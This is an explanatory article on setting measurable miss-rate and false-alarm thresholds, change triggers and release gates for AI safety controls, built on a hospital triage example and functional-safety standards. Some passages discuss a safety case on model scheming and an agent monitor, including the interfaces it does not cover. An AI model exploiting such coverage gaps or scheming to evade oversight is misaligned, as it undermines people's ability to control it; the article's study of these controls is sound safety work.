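# Measurable acceptance thresholds and change triggers for safety controls in deployed AI systems

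## Safety controls and the functional safety approach

A safety control is a part of an AI system, or of the way people operate it, that is meant to prevent or limit a specified harm. Filters block certain requests before they reach the model, or certain answers before they reach the user. Monitors check the traffic and raise an alarm. Developers also train models to refuse some requests. Permission limits keep a system out of files, accounts or equipment it should not access, and a hand-over control passes a case to a person. Any of these can fail, so an organisation that relies on one needs to know how often it fails and whether that rate changes after an update. Engineers who build protective equipment for boilers, presses and medical devices have faced both questions for decades, mostly within a discipline called functional safety.

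Imagine a hospital whose AI assistant answers messages from patients. Its safety control must send every message that describes an emergency to a nurse.

A demand is an occasion on which a control should act, such as when the hospital receives a message describing an emergency. The miss rate is the share of demands on which the control fails to act. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases on which it acts. If the control is a classifier, a model that gives each message a score, the hospital has to choose the score at which the control acts, called the operating point. Lowering it catches more emergencies but also sends the nurses more harmless messages, such as questions about parking.

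People easily confuse the operating point with the acceptance threshold. The operating point is a design setting, like the temperature at which a thermostat switches on. The acceptance threshold is the value, fixed before testing, that a measured result must meet for the control to pass. The hospital can change the operating point as often as it likes while it designs the control, but changing the acceptance threshold after seeing the results would defeat the threshold's purpose.

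### The parts that can change

The model is only one part of a deployed AI system, and each part can change while the others stay as they were.

| Part | What it is | A change that users might never notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that training produces and that determine the model's responses | The supplier puts a newer model behind the same product name |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation | Someone adds a line asking for shorter replies |
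| Tools and permissions | The programs and records the model can use, and what it may do with them | The assistant gains the right to change appointments |
| Retrieved data | Documents that the system looks up and passes to the model | A department rewrites its advice leaflet |
| Classifiers | Separate models that score inputs or outputs | An engineer retrains one, or moves its operating point |
| Sampling settings | Controls on how much chance enters the choice of each next word | A developer raises the setting to make replies less repetitive |
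| Routing | The rules that decide which model or control receives a message | Short messages start going to a cheaper model |
| Serving software | The programs that run the model on its hardware | An update cuts off very long messages |

These parts often have different owners. The supplier controls the weights, the hospital's IT staff the routing, and the clinical departments the leaflets, so a change can happen without anyone thinking of it as a change to the emergency control. Safety engineers' standard answer is configuration management, which means keeping an exact record of every part and controlling who may alter it. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), by a working group of the British Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), recommends applying it to hardware, software, data, algorithm development, communications, operating systems, third-party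 and open-source code, and AI tools. That list has no separate entry for prompts or sampling settings, which anyone running a language model should add.

### Safety that depends on something acting

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective functions working correctly when they are needed. An automatic shutdown on a steam boiler is one such function. A sensor measures the pressure, a logic unit compares it with a limit, and a valve cuts the fuel when the pressure exceeds that limit. The shutdown protects people only if the whole chain works. Another example is the light curtain on a metal press, which stops the ram when a hand breaks the beam. Thick boiler walls also improve safety, but they fall outside functional safety because they protect people without having to detect or respond to anything.

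A boiler may run for years without a demand on its shutdown. If the valve rusts open during that time, normal operation does not reveal the failure, so operators carry out proof tests, which are periodic in-service tests for such hidden failures. The hospital's control probably faces demands far more often, but its misses can be just as hard to notice. In the system's logs, an emergency message that gets a polite automatic reply looks like any other message that gets one.

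Five standards supply most of the practice that later comparisons draw on:

- IEC 61508 is the general standard for protective systems that use electrical, electronic or programmable parts. Its full title is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, IEC being the International Electrotechnical Commission, and it sorts safety functions into four bands of required reliability called safety integrity levels (SIL).
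- IEC 61511 adapts that approach to process plants such as refineries. IEC (2016) covers the whole life of a plant's protective system in it, from specification to maintenance.
- ISO 13849, from the International Organization for Standardization, deals with the safety-related parts of machine controls, including devices like the press's light curtain.
- ISO 14971 sets out how the maker of a medical device identifies hazards, judges the risks and controls them.
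- IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of medical device software.

Language models don't fit easily into this family of standards. ISO's June 2026 guidance on applying ISO 14971 to medical devices that use machine learning explicitly excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026). The harms also differ, since functional safety deals with injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment, whereas many AI controls are meant to prevent data leaks or abusive text. The same miss-rate arithmetic applies to leaks and abusive text, but an organisation can't assume that the industrial standards formally cover them.

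### Random and systematic failure

Before programmable equipment, functional safety was mainly concerned with random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. Nobody can say which day a particular relay will fail, but thousands of identical relays show a fairly stable failure rate, so engineers can plan around it by testing parts, replacing them and fitting spares. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) describes how the focus shifted towards systematic failures, which are introduced during design and development, as software took over more safety functions.

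A systematic failure comes from a mistake or omission in the specification, the design or a later change, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. If a programmer allows only three digits for a pressure reading, every copy of the program will misread 1,000 every time, from the day it is installed. Replacing the computer won't fix the fault, because only changing the design or the procedures that allowed it can do that.

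AI models also fail mainly in this way. Their behaviour comes largely from data instead of a written specification, so a gap in the data can have the same effect as a programmer's mistake. If the hospital's classifier saw almost no training messages in which patients call a heart attack "bad indigestion", it will tend to miss that phrasing whenever a patient uses it. A second copy of the classifier won't help, since it has the same gap. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one cause defeats several controls at once.

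Language models add a complication because the same message can produce different replies on different runs. Each reply is sampled at random, but the weights, prompt and settings determine the probabilities, which stay the same until someone changes one of those. A model that misses a given phrasing one time in five will keep missing it about one time in five. That is still a design fault, even though any single miss looks like bad luck.

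It still makes sense to put a rate on failures of this sort, because nobody knows which patient will write next, or in what words. The share of emergencies that fall into one of the classifier's blind spots therefore behaves like a chance quantity, and a test can estimate it. But the estimate applies only to the configuration and mix of messages tested. Last year's miss rate may be a poor guide to a classifier that has since been retrained, whereas last year's statistics on relays remain a decent guide to next year's relays.

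### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

When ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024, the mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly forbade it. The report gives engineers a way to classify cases of AI use. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report without changes.

The scheme classifies each use of AI by its role and by how well engineers can assure the technology. For the role there are four main levels:

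- Level A: AI that works inside the safety system.
- Level B: AI that engineers use only while developing the safety system.
- Level C: AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often demands arise.
- Level D: AI that can't affect the function, because engineers have walled it off.

Levels A and B each split again according to whether the AI can make decisions automatically.

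AI technology falls into one of three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Those standards only partly cover Class II, but additional methods can fill the gaps. For Class III, nobody knew of adequate methods at the time of publication. Parts of a single component can belong to different classes. For example, ordinary software methods can handle the code libraries beneath a neural network, while the network itself more likely belongs in Class II or III.

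The class of the hospital's control depends heavily on its technology. A fixed list of alarming words would probably be Class I, but as a deep-learning classifier the control would more likely be Class II or III. Because it forwards or withholds messages without human approval, it would be at level A, in the subdivision for automatic decisions. The assistant that writes the replies isn't the control, but it might be level C because the way it questions patients could affect how many emergencies they mention.

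Except at level D, the scheme provides only for AI that has finished learning during development, which rules out a control that keeps learning from live traffic. ISO and IEC explain in their introduction that continuous improvement gradually moves a function away from the behaviour that engineers tested. Developers are to derive acceptance criteria, possibly including numerical thresholds, from the properties they want and the methods they use to secure them. They must then argue that those criteria fit a general principle of acceptable risk, such as reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. According to a note, developers are to settle and confirm these criteria during development, which is not enough for an organisation that keeps changing its system after launch.

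The Bureau of Indian Standards edition also cautions that a human supervisor sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can add new risks, as when a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over from a car that was going slowly because of it. Handing a case to a nurse therefore doesn't guarantee safety and can itself go wrong.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that TR 5469 is purely informative, so nobody can breach it, although courts do treat IEC documents as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done. Ladkin also argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 can't handle "black box" software that resists analysis, and that the obvious substitute, statistical testing, is controversial for safety-related software. That objection applies to any scheme built on measured miss rates. It is a good reason to treat test results as weaker evidence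 than a sound analysis of the design, but less reason to skip testing, since a full design analysis is not usually available for a large neural network.

A three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being developed to succeed the report. Unlike the report, Part 1 will contain requirements, which engineers are to use alongside the existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute, DIN. Part 2 will contain guidance and Part 3 examples. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* specification was still a draft when its comment period closed on 10 April 2026.

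IEC 61508 is also under revision. The second edition, from 2010, remains in use. IEC had moved the software part of the third edition to the formal approval stage by 1 June 2026. The *Standards Development* page of the 61508 Association, an industry group that helps with the revision, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, indicates roughly where the new specification is heading. Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, criticises people who put some data into a system "and cheer if it showed nice behaviour". Kindermann proposes bringing functional safety management to the AI audience: managed requirements, a controlled configuration and solid proof that the concept is valid.

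### Three decisions

For an AI safety control, that discipline comes down to three decisions, which the organisation should make in writing before it needs them.

The responsible body sets the threshold before testing the control, because without one it can't tell whether the control has passed. It derives the threshold from the tolerable risk, which is the frequency of a given harm that it has decided to accept. For the hospital, this might be how often a missed emergency may lead to a patient's injury. The hospital uses that frequency to work out the highest miss rate it can allow, then tests the control against that rate.

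A pass applies only to the approved baseline, the exact configuration that passed, which covers every row of the table above. The organisation then has to decide which departures from that baseline require a new test. A change trigger is a rule, written in advance, that names a change or event of this kind, such as new weights or a nurse's report of a missed emergency. Not every change needs the full test, so the organisation uses triggers together with impact analysis, a documented judgement of which safety functions a proposed change could affect.

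Someone must then be able to stop a release. A release gate blocks a version unless the required results are present and pass. Hospitals and companies will sometimes have good reasons to release a version anyway, for example when the old one has a worse fault. In that case the responsible person issues a waiver, a recorded decision to release despite a failed or missing result, with an expiry date.

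## Deriving the required miss rate from tolerable risk

An organisation finds the highest miss rate it can accept by dividing the number of harms it will tolerate by the number it would expect without the control. The hospital's assistant receives 1,000,000 messages a year, of which about 2,000 describe emergencies. If no nurse saw those 2,000 in time, serious harm would follow in about 5% of cases, or 100 a year. The hospital's board will tolerate one such harm a year. One divided by 100 is 1%, so the control may miss at most 1% of emergencies, or about 20 messages a year.

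The division is easy. Most of the work, and nearly all of the disagreement, is in the numbers that go into it.

### The calculation step by step

Engineers at process plants do the same calculation in layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They estimate how often an event that could lead to harm will start, multiply by the chance that each existing protection fails, and compare the result with the tolerable frequency. A new safety function has to reduce the estimated frequency to the tolerable level. On a steam boiler, for example, the burner control might stick open once in ten years, the relief valve might fail to open one time in 100, and someone might be close enough to be hurt half the time. Without an automatic shutdown, that gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0005 injuries a year, or one every 2,000 years. If the plant tolerates one every 100,000 years, the shutdown may fail on at most 2% of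 its demands.

In general:

required miss rate = T ÷ (D × h × q₁ × q₂ × …)

T is the tolerable number of harms a year, D is the number of demands a year, h is the chance that a missed demand leads to harm, and each q is the chance that one of the other protections fails.

Before filling in any of these, the organisation has to define the harm it will count. The hospital might settle on death or permanent injury that earlier attention would probably have prevented. Google DeepMind skipped this step in its 2025 safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found no definition of "severe harm"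 in it. The reviewers had to supply their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

Estimating the number of demands requires nurses to read a random sample of all messages, because counting only the messages that the control escalates would leave out the emergencies it misses. Emergencies make up only 0.2% of the traffic, so a sample of 10,000 messages would contain about 20. A count of 20 is compatible with a true yearly figure from about 1,200 to 3,100.

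Other protections are easy to credit twice. Some patients who get an unhelpful automatic reply will phone for an ambulance, but the 5% already allows for them because it is the share who come to serious harm after everything they do for themselves, so the hospital takes no further credit. It could take credit if a nurse read all the automatically answered messages each evening and caught half of the missed emergencies in time. Then q would be 0.5 and the permitted miss rate would double to 2%. This requires the nurse's review to be independent of the classifier. If the software sorts the messages by the classifier's score, the emergencies the classifier missed will be at the bottom, and the two protections will tend to fail together.

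### Choosing the tolerable frequency

Regulators in older industries have mostly borrowed their limits from one another. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found three main methods: looking at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. Few regulators seem to have weighed costs against benefits systematically. Precedent is a fair guide to individual risk, because many regulators use the same limit, a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. It is a poor guide to large accidents, because the limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

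The hospital's figure of one harm in a million messages can't be compared directly with the usual individual limit of one in a million a year, because the first counts messages and the second counts people. If 100,000 patients use the assistant, one serious harm a year gives each patient an average risk of one in 100,000. That is ten times the usual limit, although not every serious harm is a death. The board can defend a looser figure if the assistant brings patients large benefits, such as quicker answers, and it should record that reasoning beside the number.

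A risk limit also has to specify which harms it covers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of the American rocket launch industry, which once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A limit for one kind of accident has to be stricter than a limit for the total. In the hospital example, the limit of one harm a year covers only missed emergencies. If it also had to cover wrong medical advice, the emergency control might get half of the allowance, and its threshold would fall to 0.5%.

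Many industries set two limits. Above the higher limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which usually means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This gives operators a reason to do better than the higher limit, which a single pass mark does not, though critics call the principle vague. If the hospital adopted it, 1% would be the higher limit, and the hospital would have to make any cheap change that brought the miss rate down to 0.5%.

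### When the 5% is uncertain

The 5% is the least certain number in the example. The hospital can count messages, but it can't leave emergencies unanswered to see what happens, so it has to estimate this figure from clinicians' judgement and records of past delays. The threshold is inversely proportional to that estimate.

| Share of unescalated emergencies that end in serious harm | Harms a year without the control | Highest miss rate that keeps harms to one a year |
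|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 5% |
| 2% | 40 | 2.5% |
| 5% | 100 | 1% |
| 10% | 200 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 400 | 0.25% |

If the true share is 10% but the hospital assumed 5%, a control that barely passes will allow two serious harms a year.

When clinicians disagree, the hospital should average their estimates of harm, not the thresholds those estimates imply. Suppose half of them put the share at 2% and half at 8%. The average is 5%, which gives a threshold of 1%. The separate thresholds are 2.5% and 0.625%, which average about 1.56%. At that miss rate, the hospital should expect about 1.56 harms a year, which is over the limit. A cautious board might use 8% and require 0.625%.

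The standard way to handle such judgements, described in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), is to treat an expert's probability as a degree of belief and update it as evidence comes in. For example, the hospital could give the clinicians' 5% the same weight as 100 observed cases, five of them harmful. If it later reviewed 40 missed emergencies and found no serious harm, the estimate would fall to 5 in 140, or about 3.6%, and the threshold would rise to about 1.4%. The board would have to make that change before the next test, so that it doesn't move the pass mark in response to a failure.

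The target of one harm a year is also a long-run average. If harms occur independently, a control that exactly meets the target will allow none in about 37% of years and two or more in about 26%. A single bad year is therefore weak evidence of an error in the calculation.

### Why the SIL bands do not transfer

IEC 61508 defines its four SILs on two scales, one for functions that face a demand no more than once a year and one for functions that face demands more often or operate continuously.

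| SIL | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on demand | Risk reduction factor at low demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The boiler shutdown, with its permitted 2%, falls in SIL 1. The low-demand scale doesn't apply to the hospital's control, which faces 2,000 demands a year, about one every four and a half hours. Its permitted 1% therefore doesn't justify writing SIL 1 or SIL 2 into a purchasing contract, even though it seems to fall on the border between them.

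On the per-hour scale, the control falls far outside the SIL bands. Twenty misses in the 8,760 hours of a year is about 0.0023 an hour, roughly 230 times the upper limit of SIL 1. To meet that limit, the control could miss only one emergency about every 11 years, a miss rate of roughly 0.004%.

Much of this mismatch comes from how the equipment fails. The per-hour scale suits a part such as a relay, which works until it breaks and then stays broken until someone repairs it. If demands are frequent, one will arrive soon after the breakdown, so the risk depends on how often the part breaks and not on the number of demands. A classifier, by contrast, can miss one message and handle the next correctly, so its misses per hour rise with traffic even when the classifier hasn't changed. The per-hour scale also doesn't account for the 95% of misses that lead to no serious harm.

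Those differences don't explain the whole gap. One serious harm a year is about 0.0001 an hour, still 11 times the upper limit of SIL 1. The hospital's target is therefore looser than any of the per-hour bands, and the board couldn't tell that from a label such as "roughly SIL 1". The label would also be misleading because a SIL requires measures against systematic failure during development, which a measured miss rate can't replace. The hospital should state its requirement as misses per demand, without referring to a SIL.

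### The medical route and the dispute over software

Makers of medical devices also work from probability and severity, but under ISO 14971 each maker writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304*, an account of quality assurance for a radiotherapy unit, describes the procedure. The maker estimates the probability and severity of a harm, compares the result with its criteria for that device, and adds control measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. It should prefer a safer design, then protective measures, then warnings. The hospital's derivation would fit this procedure, though the board would still have to set the limit of one harm a year itself.

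Clause 4.3 of IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, requires manufacturers to assume that software will fail with a probability of 1. The explanation beside the clause limits this assumption to choosing a safety class, but manufacturers tend to overlook it, according to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device regulation. If the assumption also applied to deriving a miss rate, every software control would count as having already failed, and the hospital's 100 harms a year would remain whatever the tests found.

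*Threat Assessment and Risk Analysis (TARA) for Interoperable Medical Devices* summarises the standard's three software classes. Software is in class A if its errors cannot create an unacceptable risk after other safeguards are applied. Otherwise, it is in class B if the possible injury is not serious, and class C if it could be serious or fatal. The class determines how rigorously the maker must develop the software. If the hospital's control counted as medical device software, a missed heart attack could put it in class C, but the hospital would still need another way to set a miss rate. Under the standard, the maker cannot count a low failure probability when choosing the class, but this does not prevent the hospital from measuring one.

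The current text of IEC 62304 is the 2006 edition as changed by IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015), which brought a risk-based approach into the classification. In July 2026 the Johner Institute thought the second edition might not appear until 2029. Its drafters seem to be moving towards a distinction between defects and failures, which suits AI well. The draft treats defects as certain but lets the maker assume a lower likelihood of failure if it can justify one, according to Kaestner and Furlong in *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*. A maker that can't quantify the likelihood must assume the highest level. Kaestner, who has worked on the standard since 2013, warns that the wording may change.

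The hospital's classifier certainly has blind spots, so the probability of a defect is 1. If the control passes, the chance that an emergency falls into a blind spot is at most 1%, and the chance that serious harm then follows is 5%. Multiplying these probabilities gives at most 0.05% per emergency, or one serious harm in 2,000 emergencies.

The hospital needs only enough precision to choose between, say, 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and its data can support a choice that coarse. A threshold of 0.97% would be false precision. Some engineers will say the same of 1%, because a systematic fault is either there or not. The 1% does hold only for one mix of messages, which the hospital should state. But the usual alternative is a phrase such as "as reliable as possible", which gives no basis for failing a release.

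The hospital can't avoid this problem by requiring a perfect filter. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a limit on filters that check a language model's outputs. A filter is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists only when some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the rule forbids it, because an exact filter would itself give such an algorithm. The algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a rule against programs that would do something harmful when run. An algorithm for that rule would also solve the halting problem, which means deciding whether a given program ever stops, and Turing showed that no algorithm can do this in general. Every filter for a rule of that kind makes infinitely many mistakes.

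A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them very rarely. Amer and colleagues show that the theorem puts no lower limit on the average error rate, and that an exact filter always exists in principle if outputs have a maximum length, although there may be no general method for building it. Their result therefore doesn't give the hospital a number for its miss rate, and it concerns model outputs, whereas the hospital's control reads patients' messages. The theorem does rule out a general promise of perfection. The practical advice is to write a rule about meaning or effect as a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary.

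An average error rate is a poor measure of the risk from someone who is searching for gaps. If attackers account for a share α of all uses, succeed with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ each time they succeed, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however low the average error rate is. The hospital can use an average because patients having heart attacks don't try to avoid detection, but a filter against weapons instructions needs a separate threshold for determined attackers.

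Zero misses is a reasonable requirement for some controls. A monitor that observes every action and can block any of them can enforce a ban on named actions exactly, such as a ban on deleting a patient's record.

### Thresholds set by comparison

A hospital that distrusted its 5% figure could instead require only that the control be no worse than some baseline. European transport regulation has a similar principle called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. AI evaluators often have little choice but to make this kind of comparison. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that many AI systems have no stable set of right answers to test against. In such cases, evaluators infer safety by comparing the AI system with a human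 or automated system that nobody ever formally certified.

A "no worse than before" threshold allows as much risk as the process it is compared with. If receptionists used to read the messages and missed 3% of emergencies, the threshold allows 60 misses and three serious harms a year. The board might accept that for a while, but it is three times the board's stated limit.

A moving comparator is worse, because small increases can add up. Suppose the hospital compares each version with the one before and ignores any rise of up to 0.2 percentage points as noise. Ten releases could then take the miss rate from 1% to 3% without failing a test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the same danger across the industry. Developers compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors'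 models, so total risk can rise without anyone noticing. Koessler and colleagues add that a company which includes its competitors' expected systems in the baseline may behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to do so. They also want any increase stated in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Comparing versions can reveal a decline that a fixed threshold misses. If the approved version misses 0.4% of emergencies and an update misses 0.9%, the update passes a 1% threshold even though it more than doubles the expected harm. A sensible policy is to reject any version whose miss rate exceeds the risk-derived limit, and to investigate any version that is clearly worse than a fixed reference version. Keeping the reference fixed prevents small declines from accumulating unnoticed over successive updates.

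### Risks that nobody can count

The hospital's calculation works because emergencies are common and someone can count the harms. For a catastrophe, such as a biological attack that a model made possible, most of the inputs are missing. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents, that the reasons AI systems fail are poorly understood, and that knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe without a safeguard anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, and society would tolerate one in a million. The required miss rate is then somewhere between 1% and 0.001%, which is too wide a range to decide whether to release a model.

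For that reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk estimates inform such decisions for now but not determine them. Companies would rely mainly on capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards), which are easier to test. But as Ziosi and colleagues note, these thresholds mostly capture whether a harm is possible and often neglect the circumstances that make it likely, so it is hard to say how strong a safeguard should be. Connecting capability thresholds to risk requires first stating the tolerable risk, then modeling the paths from a capability to the harm, and setting the threshold where the estimated risk would cross the limit.

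Researchers have since started to build models of this kind. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with the risk of each attack scenario without AI, then estimates how that risk changes when attackers have AI help. It models each scenario as a Bayesian network, a map of events linked by probabilities, and samples from the network repeatedly to produce a range of results. The range shows which inputs cause most of the uncertainty, and so where better data would help most. Many of the inputs are still expert judgements, and sampling doesn't make them more reliable.

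Barrett and colleagues' review of DeepMind's safety case shows how far practice is from this. They found no quantitative target for reducing risk and concluded that nobody could therefore determine what quality of evidence would be sufficient. But when they weighed the evidence themselves, they used verbal grades from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation" rather than publishing point estimates, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

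A developer can set a target before it can show that it meets it, and the target then makes the shortfall visible. For catastrophic harms, that may be all the calculation can do for now. This limit doesn't justify abandoning the calculation for the many controls, like the hospital's, that deal with frequent, countable harms.

### Who may set the tolerable level

Choosing the tolerable frequency means deciding how much harm to accept in return for a benefit, and a hospital board or a software company may not be entitled to make that decision. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set such limits for the most capable models. DeepMind has similarly left it to society to decide which harms count as severe. Barrett and colleagues answer that until society agrees, the developer has to state what scale of harm its argument covers.

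They are right, because releasing a system means accepting some level of harm, whether or not anyone has stated it. If the hospital launched a control that missed 4% of emergencies without discussing what it would tolerate, it would in effect have accepted four serious harms a year. A written figure at least gives patients and regulators something to dispute. The board is already responsible for patients' safety, and it can consult patients before it sets the figure. If a regulator later set a lower figure, that would override the board's.

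A harder problem is that a fixed limit gives a team that is keen to launch an incentive to lower its risk estimates. The team can leave the limit of one harm a year unchanged and argue the 5% down to 2%, which raises the permitted miss rate to 2.5%. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and breaking the risk into separate events, with different people estimating each. The hospital could ask one group to estimate the number of emergencies and another to estimate the share that end in serious harm, and keep the team that builds the control out of both groups. The board would then approve all the inputs together, before anyone tests the control.

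## Choosing the measures for one control and for several together

A control that sent every message to a nurse would meet the hospital's 1% threshold because it would miss no emergencies, but it would also make the assistant pointless. The hospital therefore needs to limit false alarms as well as misses. It has to set both limits before testing, because engineers can always improve one rate by worsening the other.

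Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alerts when emergencies are rare. Of the 1,000,000 messages a year, 998,000 are ordinary, so a 1% false-alarm rate sends nurses 9,980 false alerts. If the control also misses 1% of the 2,000 emergencies, it sends them 1,980 real alerts, so only about one alert in six is real. The hospital can base its limit on the false-alarm rate on how much time the nurses have. If a false alert takes three minutes to dismiss and the nurses can spare an hour and a half a day, they can handle 30 false alerts a day, or about 1.1% of ordinary messages.

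### Moving the operating point

Scores in this table run from 0 to 1, and a message that scores at or above the operating point goes to a nurse. The rates are invented, but most classifiers show the same pattern.

| Operating point | Miss rate | Emergencies missed a year | False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 10 | 3% | 29,940 | 1 in 16 |
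| 0.3 | 1% | 20 | 1% | 9,980 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 40 | 0.4% | 3,992 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.7 | 5% | 100 | 0.1% | 998 | 2 in 3 |

If the acceptance thresholds are 1% for misses and 1% for false alarms, only the 0.3 setting passes. If no setting met both thresholds, the hospital would need either a better classifier, or more nurses and a looser limit on false alarms.

A single summary score hides this trade-off. A control that never raised an alert would still classify 99.8% of messages correctly. The F1 score, common in machine learning, combines the share of emergencies caught with the share of alerts that are real. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, for example, gives F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% on two public test sets for the larger of two moderation models. F1 gives a missed emergency the same weight as a false alarm. In the table above, it would be about 28%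 at an operating point of 0.3 and 78% at 0.7, so a team that maximised F1 would choose 0.7, which leads to five serious harms a year.

Industrial engineers call a false alarm that shuts down equipment a spurious trip. Their standards define SILs for failures to act but no matching levels for spurious trips, mainly because a needless shutdown usually loses money rather than harming people. Some companies set their own levels based on what a shutdown would cost them. But a shutdown function that trips too often also adds safety risk, because starting up and shutting down are among the most dangerous operations in a process plant.

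The hospital has a similar problem. Nurses who find that five alerts in six are false may start to skim them. If they overlook 1% of the real alerts, another 20 emergencies a year go unseen, which doubles the number of misses. The hospital should therefore measure misses up to the point where a nurse responds, not only at the classifier's output.

### Delay, downtime and uneven results

The hospital derived its 1% from emergencies that no nurse sees in time, so an alert that arrives too late counts as a miss. Process engineers compare a shutdown's response time with the process safety time, the interval between the start of a dangerous condition and the harm. A boiler valve that takes 20 seconds to close is no use if the pressure becomes dangerous in 10. The hospital might allow ten minutes between a message arriving and a nurse opening it. It should look at the slowest alerts as well as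 the average, since the average can be four minutes even when some messages wait an hour at night.

The design of a control largely determines how fast it can act. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that checks for signs that an AI agent is exceeding its instructions. It runs while the agent works and can pause or end a conversation, but harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. For some high-risk uses, OpenAI has a separate control against misuse that pauses the reply while a second check runs. This protects better against fast harms, but it makes users wait, including those who asked for nothing harmful.

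Availability is the share of time for which the control is working. If the hospital's control is down for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours, and the assistant keeps answering patients, roughly ten emergencies will get no alert. That uses half of the 20 misses allowed for the year, so the classifier may miss only about 0.5% of the emergencies that reach it. A better design would stop the automatic replies during an outage and send every message to staff. Staff would have about 5,000 extra messages a year to handle, but the outages would not raise the miss rate.

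Gaps in coverage have the same effect as downtime. OpenAI does not apply the agent monitor to one of its programming interfaces, and for certain requests through another, the monitor can send an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation. An organisation that measured such a monitor only on the traffic it covers would underestimate the miss rate for the whole service.

A control can also have an acceptable overall miss rate but serve one group of people badly. Suppose 1,900 of the hospital's emergencies arrive in English and 100 in other languages. If the control misses 0.5% of the first group and 10% of the second, it misses about 20 in total and meets the 1% limit, but it is 20 times as likely to miss an emergency that isn't in English. The hospital should set a limit for each large language group and for each type of emergency that it expects to be hard to classify, such as suicidal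 messages that never mention suicide. These limits can be somewhat looser than the overall one, because small groups have few test cases. The hospital should choose the groups before it sees the results.

### Conformal risk control

Engineers often pick an operating point by scoring a set of labelled cases and choosing the setting at which the miss rate looks acceptable. This tends to be slightly optimistic, because they have chosen the setting to suit those particular cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, correct for this with a small margin. For a control that either catches an emergency or misses it, their rule is to take the highest operating point at which

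(misses + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of labelled emergencies and α is the target miss rate. With 999 labelled emergencies and a target of 1%, the rule allows nine misses, so the hospital sets the operating point at the tenth-lowest score. With fewer than 99 emergencies, even zero misses would not satisfy the rule, and the hospital would have to fall back on alerting nurses to everything.

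The added 1 stands for the next emergency, whose score is not yet known. If that emergency is like the 999 earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000. The control misses the emergency only if its score is among the ten lowest, which has a 10 in 1,000 chance, or 1%. This argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works or how the scores are distributed, which makes it attractive for neural networks.

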